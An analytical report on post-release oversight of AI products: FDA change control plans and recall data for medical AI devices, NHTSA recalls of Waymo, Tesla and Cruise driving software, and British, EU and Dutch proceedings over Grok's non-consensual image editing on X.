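The modification protocol explains how the developer will collect new data, retrain the model, test it against set pass marks and release the update. The developer has to keep the test data separate from the training process, because a model tuned to the test would score misleadingly well. It also has to compare each new version with both the original device and the current version. If it compared only with the current version, and each update were allowed to lower sensitivity by two percentage points, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 94 to 84 per cent without any of them failing.

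The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Two updates that are harmless alone can cause problems together, for instance if one makes an alarm more sensitive and the other connects it to a noisier sensor.

The FDA wants plans to contain a small number of specific changes that the developer can test. A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and it generally cannot extend the device to new diseases or groups of patients. The FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests that developers set limits on how far these can go. The guidance includes invented examples:

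| Device | Change covered by its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to cut false alarms while detecting instability about as well | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software to patients |
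| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

In the ventilator example, the plan allows the change itself, but the developer could not carry out the test it had agreed to.

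The FDA recommends that the label state that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs or what inputs it needs. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance, though developers may leave out trade secrets. The FDA also asks developers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data through the new model and tell people if the results differ in a clinically important way, but it does not require them to do so.

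The FDA does not review the test results before an update goes out under a plan. The developer keeps them in its records, where inspectors can examine them, and summarises the change in its next submission. Even then, the agency does not intend to reassess changes that followed the plan. In effect, the developer's own audit against an FDA-approved standard replaces FDA review of each update. Selling a device changed in breach of its plan is generally illegal. The FDA can seek to have the device seized or its sale stopped, but only if it discovers the breach.

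### An update that narrowly fails

In a hypothetical example, a developer sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. The developer's plan allows retraining on new scans if the updated model passes a test of sensitivity, the share of true cases that it detects. The model passes if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity is at least 90 per cent. The test uses 200 scans from patients with confirmed bleeding.

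The updated model detects 188 of the 200 cases, or 94 per cent. The plan specifies the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is 0.94, *n* is 200, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval runs from about 89.8 to 96.5 per cent. Its lower end is below 90 per cent, so the developer cannot release the update under the plan.

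One more detected case would have raised the lower end to 90.4 per cent, and the update would have passed. Blocking the update even when it misses by one scan prevents the developer from retesting until it gets lucky. A model with a true sensitivity of only 90 per cent has about a 1.7 per cent chance of passing this test once, but about a 16 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten tries on fresh scans. The FDA therefore expects the protocol to commit the developer to recording a failure and withholding the update. The developer may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Otherwise it can keep selling the existing version or ask the FDA to review the update in a new submission.

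A small test also blocks good updates. A model with a true sensitivity of 94 per cent would fail this test slightly more than half the time. With 400 scans, it would fail about one time in six, so the developer has good reason to specify a larger test in the plan.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

The main objection to these plans is that they cover only changes the developer foresaw. A plan doesn't help if researchers invent a better kind of model or if doctors find a new use for the software. Performance can also fall when a hospital starts treating different patients or buys new scanners.

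*Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a 2025 paper in favour of the approach, replies that the traditional single approval, which assumes the product will stay the same, suits AI even less. This is a good answer for new functions. A regulator should examine unforeseen changes afresh, and the normal submission route remains open for them. EU law also distinguishes between foreseen and unforeseen changes in a similar way.

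The reply is less convincing on falling performance. A plan can make a measured shift in the data a trigger for retraining, so the developer does not have to predict the cause, but someone has to measure the shift. The FDA asks developers how they will monitor a device in use and whether they could return it to an earlier version. It also lets them explain why no special monitoring is necessary.

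### How many devices have plans

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (about 17 per cent) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. No count for later years appears to be public. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the total number of authorised AI devices grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025. By December 2026, the total was more than 1,600. Most of these devices came to market before the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024, so devices with plans are probably still a minority.

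The device Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's developer retrained the model under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and for specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The developer also had to confirm before release that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

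Outsiders would struggle to check a subgroup comparison like this for most devices. Only 26 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the developer's data.

### Recalls after clearance

Recalls provide some of the evidence on how AI devices perform after clearance. A recall may remove a device from the market or, like many car recalls, only correct it, for example with a software update.

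Lee and colleagues matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3 per cent of the total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. These early recalls affected only about 3 per cent of the devices, some of which had several.

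The remedies were often slow. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020. This finding supports their proposal that the FDA require prospective testing, or issue clearances that expire unless the developer supplies further evidence.

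A later study gives this proposal less support. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent for devices with one, but much of this gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost entirely. Their method shrinks weak effects, so it may understate the value of clinical studies.

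Hardware made a bigger difference. Recalls affected 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of software sold on its own. Many recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have little to do with the AI. Lee and colleagues also found that companies listed on the stock market made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products too early, but listed companies may also have more recalls because they sell more hardware.

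These studies also do not show whether change control plans make devices safer. Their data end before the FDA finalised its guidance, and neither study compares devices with and without plans. However, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* identifies software changes as a notable cause of recalls, which is some evidence that the plans address a real problem.

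### What the reporting database cannot show

Companies and hospitals must also report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of those reports.

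These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. The database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, and the manufacturers may have been unusually careful about reporting. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could be fatal if it happened again.

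None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32 per cent gave no date, and 73 per cent did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional. The event categories can also mislead. The database listed two deaths, both of glucose monitor users, but the accounts did not link either death to the device. In another case, the company reported an injury after its heart test gave a patient a false negative result, then traced the error to a human analyst.

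Better forms could fix some of these faults, but not the basic problem that each report concerns a single event. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells a patient there is an 80 per cent chance of disease. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be working properly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but no individual report would reveal it.

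The same applies to a gradual decline. Suppose the brain-scan software's sensitivity falls from 94 to 88 per cent because a hospital has bought new scanners. Among 1,000 patients with bleeding, it now misses 120 instead of 60. A doctor who learns of one missed case cannot tell whether the old version would have missed it too, and has no particular reason to report a malfunction. Doctors who find the software unhelpful may also stop using it without reporting a problem.

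Babic and colleagues propose that developers report every three months on significant changes to their training data and to the conditions in which people use the device. These reports would give the FDA earlier warning of some problems, but not of a shift in patients or equipment that the developer had failed to notice.

### Monitoring and language models

The FDA has taken some steps towards collecting the missing evidence. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, it issued draft guidance in 2025 on how developers should plan to detect shifts in data after release. Like the guidance on change control plans, it recommends good practice but does not create a legal duty.

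The agency has also hired ECRI, an organisation that studies patient safety, to build a national system for tracking how AI performs in hospitals. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results in dashboards and evaluation reports. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027.

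If ECRI records every use of a device, including those in which nothing went wrong, and notes the software version each time, its system could supply the failure rates that MAUDE cannot. The results could look better than normal practice, because hospitals that volunteer may have better equipment and more technical staff than others. The contract does not give the FDA any new power to act on this evidence.

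Devices built on language models are harder to fit into a change control plan. The brain-scan software gives one kind of answer, and a test can count how many are right. A language model that drafts treatment advice can leave out an allergy, recommend the wrong dose or invent a test result, and the developer would need a way to measure each kind of error. The dispute over Pieces Technologies' advertised error rate showed that a reported rate depends heavily on which errors count as severe. The device may also run on another company's general-purpose model. If that company withdraws the version in use, the developer has to change the device at a time it did not choose.

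The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate generative AI medical devices. In a discussion paper published in August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on risk, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. It proposed judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Under this approach, a chatbot that explains a diagnosis to a patient would probably face lighter checks than software that orders treatment itself. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supported the idea but wanted the FDA to refine it.

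More than 500 comments came in, with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In October, American and British officials were still discussing what framework would be suitable, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

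## Recalls of driverless and driver-assistance software

Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. They do not need the government's approval before selling a vehicle, whereas developers of medical devices usually do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the vehicle standards and acts if vehicles on the road turn out to have a dangerous fault. No federal standard tests how well software drives, so federal control of driverless cars depends heavily on finding faults after release and making companies correct them.

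### How a fault becomes a recall

Under a law dating from 1966, a manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety defect, even if they meet every federal standard. It must tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a defect exists, and it must fix the vehicles free of charge.

NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative. It normally starts with a preliminary evaluation and may proceed to a more detailed engineering analysis. If a manufacturer refuses to recall a vehicle that NHTSA considers defective, the agency can order a recall, but it must give the company a hearing and may have to defend the order in court. Most companies agree to a "voluntary" recall long before that. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query and may then demand another recall.

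Manufacturers can now carry out many recalls by sending new software to the car over a mobile connection, without a garage visit. Because these updates are still legally recalls, the company has to describe the fault and the remedy in a public report, and NHTSA can hold it to that description. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the word "recall" "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for such an update.

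A company can also limit where its cars drive until it has a fix. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, did this in 2026 after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA recorded that by 20 April Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated the maps in every affected car. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy, and NHTSA required an amended report describing it.

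### The crash-reporting order

Since June 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless systems and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

NHTSA relaxed the order from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they can leave out minor driverless crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. The government presented these changes as a cut in paperwork. The changes also make it harder to compare driver-assistance crashes before and after June 2025, since a fall in reports could come from the new rules.

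Regulators still learn of serious crashes quickly under the order. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in California. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. But the order does not cover dangerous driving that ends without a crash, so a company need not report that its car drove past children getting off a school bus.

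### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas and Georgia must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of it from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents were highly likely to have happened before.

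The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses, and by 20 November it had documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

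| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known violation caused by the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school travel times |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |
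| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into the fix |

Waymo filed the recall report more than three weeks after the last car had received the fix, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, had to email Waymo in late November to ask whether it had fixed the problem and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall.

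The district soon argued that the fix had failed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported the district's complaint that five violations had occurred after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. This is weak evidence, since Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November and some of the five cars may still have had the old software. Violations after that date are stronger evidence. The district reported one on 1 December, according to the AI Incident Database, and its total had reached 24 by mid-January.

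The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

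Waymo may therefore have repaired the fault it described while its service as a whole kept breaking the law. NHTSA had allowed for this possibility in its December demand for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), by defining the system under investigation to include equipment and data "on or off the vehicle". It asked for video of any remote assistance, the software version in each incident, and every relevant change since March 2020. A company that fails to answer such a demand fully can be fined up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

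In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 cars. It said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. That could be true even if violations had become half as frequent after the fix, because the period after the fix was almost a year, compared with about two months between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair. Schools and police were also looking out for Waymo cars by then.

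Waymo says it has "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but inconclusive, because schools were closed for part of that time and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it. NHTSA has kept its total count confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how the violations were spread over the year. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have reached a conclusion by early December 2026. None of the school bus incidents is known to have injured a child.

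### How many buses it takes to check a fix

To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered, as well as how many they passed illegally. In December, it demanded the number of encounters for each car.

Suppose cars made the error once in every 1,000 encounters before a fix. If the fix did nothing, the chance of getting through *n* encounters without an error would be 0.999ⁿ.

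| Encounters without an error | Chance of this result if the fix did nothing |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

It therefore takes about 3,000 error-free encounters to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is now below one in 1,000. The number needed is roughly three divided by the error rate being ruled out. If one error occurs during the check, the number rises to about 4,750. A rate below one in 1,000 may not be good enough, and showing that errors are at least ten times rarer than before would take about 30,000 error-free encounters.

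Small trials prove little by this standard. In early December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of testing with two cars. Even if the cars had approached a bus 100 times without an error, an unrepaired system with the error rate above would have had a 90% chance of doing the same. The session could still help Waymo's engineers collect data on how the buses' signals looked. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the session.

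A large fleet can collect the evidence much faster. Waymo has said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week (Education Week, 2026), so it might gather 3,000 encounters in a week or less. But if only one in 50 involves a car approaching from a side street, as in the Atlanta incident, the fleet needs about 150,000 encounters to test that situation 3,000 times.

If a Waymo car does not recognise a school bus, its log may not record the encounter, and the error could go unnoticed. Cameras on the buses provide an independent check, because an investigator could compare their footage with Waymo's logs for the same streets and times.

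The count has to start again whenever the company changes software that could affect the result, because the earlier encounters tested a different version. Suppose a smaller company's cars meet 500 stopped buses a week and it updates their software every four weeks. Each version gets only 2,000 encounters, so the company never reaches 3,000 with any of them. It could combine encounters from different versions only if it had good reason to think those versions respond to buses the same way.

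It can be hard to tell before release which updates will affect safety. Waymo's August release changed a general prediction method, and its effect on how the cars behaved around school buses showed up only on the road. A developer can reduce this risk by replaying recorded encounters through each new version in a simulator before releasing it. Replays are inexpensive and can include every past failure, but they cannot cover situations that nobody has recorded, and a replay of the software alone would not have caught the remote assistant's mistake in January. The FDA can approve such a test in advance for planned changes to a medical device, but NHTSA has no general power to do the same for vehicle software.

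### Tesla's Autopilot recall

A fix meant to change how people behave is harder to check. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because drivers were relying too heavily on Autopilot. Autopilot's Autosteer feature keeps a car in its lane, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over.

NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021. It examined 956 crashes in which the system was reportedly in use and excluded about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault, leaving 467. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In most of the others, the car left the road, either on a slippery surface or after the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which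 foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part.

NHTSA said Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. Tesla tells drivers that they remain responsible for the car, but NHTSA said a company must also design for the mistakes it can expect drivers to make. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall. The software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

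In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query. Crashes had continued, and the agency's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. The agency also noted that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. The following month it told Tesla it had identified 20 crashes in cars thought to have the update.

Twenty crashes cannot show whether the update helped without a figure for how far the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on. The crash counts are also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla received data mainly from crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device, which make up about 18 per cent of the crashes reported to police. A faster test would compare how often drivers looked away from the road for several seconds at a time before and after the update, because such lapses are far more common than crashes.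 The query was still open in late 2025, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a result since.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

All these checks rely on information that the company supplies. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet under the car.

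Cruise described the first part of the crash to reporters and regulators but did not clearly tell them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw at a meeting the next day ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the full video clearly. Cruise's staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to NHTSA.

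The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

The fines came later and were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions of dollars:

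- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services, in June 2024.
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for the incomplete crash reports, in September 2024. Cruise also had to give the agency extra information on its driving and its software for at least two years.
- $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report to NHTSA, in November 2024. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise met certain conditions.

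Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. The cost of the business and growing competition also contributed. The DMV suspended the permits partly because it could no longer rely on what the company told it, so a frank account would have done Cruise less harm.

Regulators could hardly have detected this fault from statistics, so they need a truthful account of crashes like this one. Cruise estimated that, without the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have occurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the calculation above, checking the fix on the road would take at least 30 million miles without a repeat. Cruise's cars had driven only about five million miles without a human driver, so the company had to rely on simulations and staged tests.

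### The case for fast correction

Manufacturers argue that software updates make recalls faster and more complete. Waymo updated all 3,067 of its affected cars within 13 days. In an ordinary recall, owners have to book a repair, and a large share of the vehicles may still have the fault a year later. A driverless-car company can also apply what it learns from one incident to every car, whereas only the driver who gets a ticket learns from it.

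This is a strong argument for allowing quick updates, but the school bus fault spread the same way as the fix, through a release that Waymo sent to its fleet in August. Austin's school police noticed that people tended not to reoffend after a ticket, but an officer told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Waymo cars "were not learning". For nearly two months after the release, each violation gave Waymo information but did not change how the cars drove.

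Waymo also defended its Austin service by citing its safety record, telling CBS News that its cars had a fifth as many injury-related crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many that injured pedestrians (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). If these figures are right, taking the cars off the road at school travel times could put more children at risk from human drivers. Human drivers pass school buses too. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus that the Waymo car passed.

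But a good average does not excuse a specific fault that the company can correct. Waymo refused to suspend service at the times the district requested. As a compromise, it could have routed its cars around streets with bus stops for a few weeks. The district could do little about the refusal because Texas barred local authorities from regulating driverless cars, and the state's own permit rules did not take full effect until 2026. At $300 per ticket, fines for all 24 violations would have totaled $7,200.

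### A recall agency and a permit authority

In California the DMV could have stopped the cars while it investigated.

| | NHTSA | California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | None | Permits to test and deploy driverless cars |
| Driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot | Covered | No permit needed |
| Reach | The whole country | California |
| Grounds for forcing action | A safety defect | An unreasonable risk to the public, or misleading information, among others |
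| Speed if the company resists | Months or years | Immediate, with a hearing afterwards |
| Main sanctions | Recall, fines, court orders | Restriction, suspension or loss of the permit |

NHTSA investigations and DMV permit suspensions differ mainly in whom delay hurts. While NHTSA investigates, the company can normally keep its cars on the road, so it has little reason to hurry. After the DMV suspends a permit, the company earns nothing until it satisfies the agency that its cars are safe. The company therefore answers quickly, but a mistaken suspension could take safe cars off the road and ruin a small company before anyone hears its appeal. NHTSA's process protects companies more, and its remedies apply to cars in states that have no permit authority.

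The two agencies' powers can work together, as they did in November 2026. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Three of the cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Within days Waymo filed two federal recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo called the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and was still developing the remedy for closed lanes.

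NHTSA had investigated Waymo cars entering construction zones before, along with other unexpected behaviour. It opened that investigation in May 2024 and closed it in July 2025, citing the company's recalls (Asianet Newsable, 2025). The cause may have been different in 2026, but the DMV limited the danger directly in the meantime by keeping the cars off the freeways.

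## The Grok image feature on X

Grok is a chatbot developed by xAI. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the social network X. In late December 2025 X gave its users a way to have Grok alter other people's pictures, and many used it to undress or sexualise real people without their consent. The results appeared in public posts, so detecting them did not require special equipment like the bus cameras Austin's school district needed to catch Waymo's cars. British and EU regulators opened investigations in January 2026 and had not finished them by early December. Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit group, won a court order about seven weeks after first writing to the companies.

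### What the feature did

Musk announced the feature on or around 29 December. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgement* (2026), users could ask the Grok account on X to generate an image, or select "Edit image with Grok" on any picture there. The second option opened Grok's app or website, which had a button for sharing the result on X. Grok did not check whether the person in the picture had agreed.

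The most widely quoted estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It calculated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to depict children. CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of roughly 4.6 million and scaled up the results. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

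A bigger difficulty is that "sexualised" is not a legal category. It includes images of adults in swimwear, and CCDH could not tell who had consented. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, by the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats a central estimate as a minimum and apparent age as a legal finding. The New York Times used a narrower definition and found 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, which is still 200,000 a day.

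The companies changed the feature at least four times in January. They say that on 4 January they strengthened the safeguards against sexualised images of children. Around 9 January they limited image generation to paying users, and on 14 January X announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Two days later The Guardian reported that its journalists could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them in revealing clothing and post the videos on X. xAI says it had tightened the safeguards again worldwide by 20 January.

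Three sets of proceedings ran side by side in 2026:

| Date | United Kingdom | European Union | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–12 January | Ofcom contacts X, then opens an investigation | Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok | |
| 26 January | | Commission opens an investigation | |
| 3–4 February | Ofcom explains that it cannot investigate image creation by the standalone chatbot | | Offlimits demands that the companies stop |
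| February–March | Ofcom tests X and Grok with its own accounts | | Offlimits sues, and tests Grok three days before the hearing |
| 26 March | | Parliament votes for a ban on undressing tools | Court issues its order |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case | | |
| Early December | Investigation open | Investigation open; ban applies from 2 December | No known appeal |

### Ofcom and the standalone chatbot

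Britain's Online Safety Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom therefore has to show that X's assessment or precautions were inadequate, not just that illegal images appeared on X, and X holds much of the evidence. In the week after it opened the investigation, Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. When X announced new safeguards in mid-January, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" and kept the investigation open.

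On 3 February Ofcom (2026) described a gap in the law. The Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. An image that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the internet, generally falls outside the Act unless the image is pornographic or the user can share it with the chatbot's other users. If the image is pornographic, the chatbot's provider only has to keep children from seeing it.

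Suppose a man uses the standalone Grok app to make an intimate image of a colleague and then posts it on X. Ofcom can investigate how X handled the post, but not how xAI let him make the image. The man himself can be prosecuted, because since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create such an image or ask for one. Ofcom said it was still considering whether xAI had broken the separate rules on age checks for pornography.

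Privacy law may fill part of the gap, since it applies to anyone who uses personal data, including model developers. The Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully to develop and run Grok, and whether they built in appropriate safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a similar inquiry into GDPR compliance that month, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026).

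Ofcom also ran its own tests. Its *Transparency notice* (2023, updated several times since) states that Ofcom researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices to study X and Grok on X in February and March 2026. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, calls this a "behavioural audit" and dates the announcement to 17 February.

Tests like these let a regulator check a product without relying on the company's description of it. They have the usual limits of black-box access, and there were two more in this case. First, a test in February could not show how Grok had behaved in early January, before the changes, so it was better suited to checking the fix than to proving the original breach. Second, Ofcom had announced the tests, which gave X time to prepare. For compliance checks on a small number of platforms from summer 2026, Ofcom has said it will use accounts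 "not attributable to Ofcom" where necessary, which makes it harder for a company to treat the inspector better than its other users. Ofcom has not published the results of its Grok tests.

*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom's page on its case against the Dublin company that runs X in Europe, explains that investigators found a fault in X's age checks. Under certain conditions, accounts that had not proved their owner was an adult could open pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. X fixed this immediately. In October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making any finding on it, to concentrate on illegal content.

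This was a useful correction, but the fault had little to do with the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation. After nine months, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on the central question of whether X did enough to keep illegal images off its service. It planned another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. However, most of the companies it has fined under the Act have not paid.

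Some governments moved faster by blocking the product. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok around 10 January and restored it within about three weeks, after X gave assurances about safeguards. Ofcom would have to ask a court to order a block, and it said in February that the law sets a high bar for this because blocking affects freedom of expression.

### The EU's duty to assess a feature before launch

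The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. At least once a year, they must assess how their services could spread illegal content or cause other serious harm, and they must reduce the risks they find. They must also assess these risks before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

The European Commission enforces these duties. On 8 January it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026. The companies were changing the feature every few days, so without the order investigators might have been unable to establish what X knew in December or how the first version worked. The order will expire while the case is still open unless the Commission extends it.

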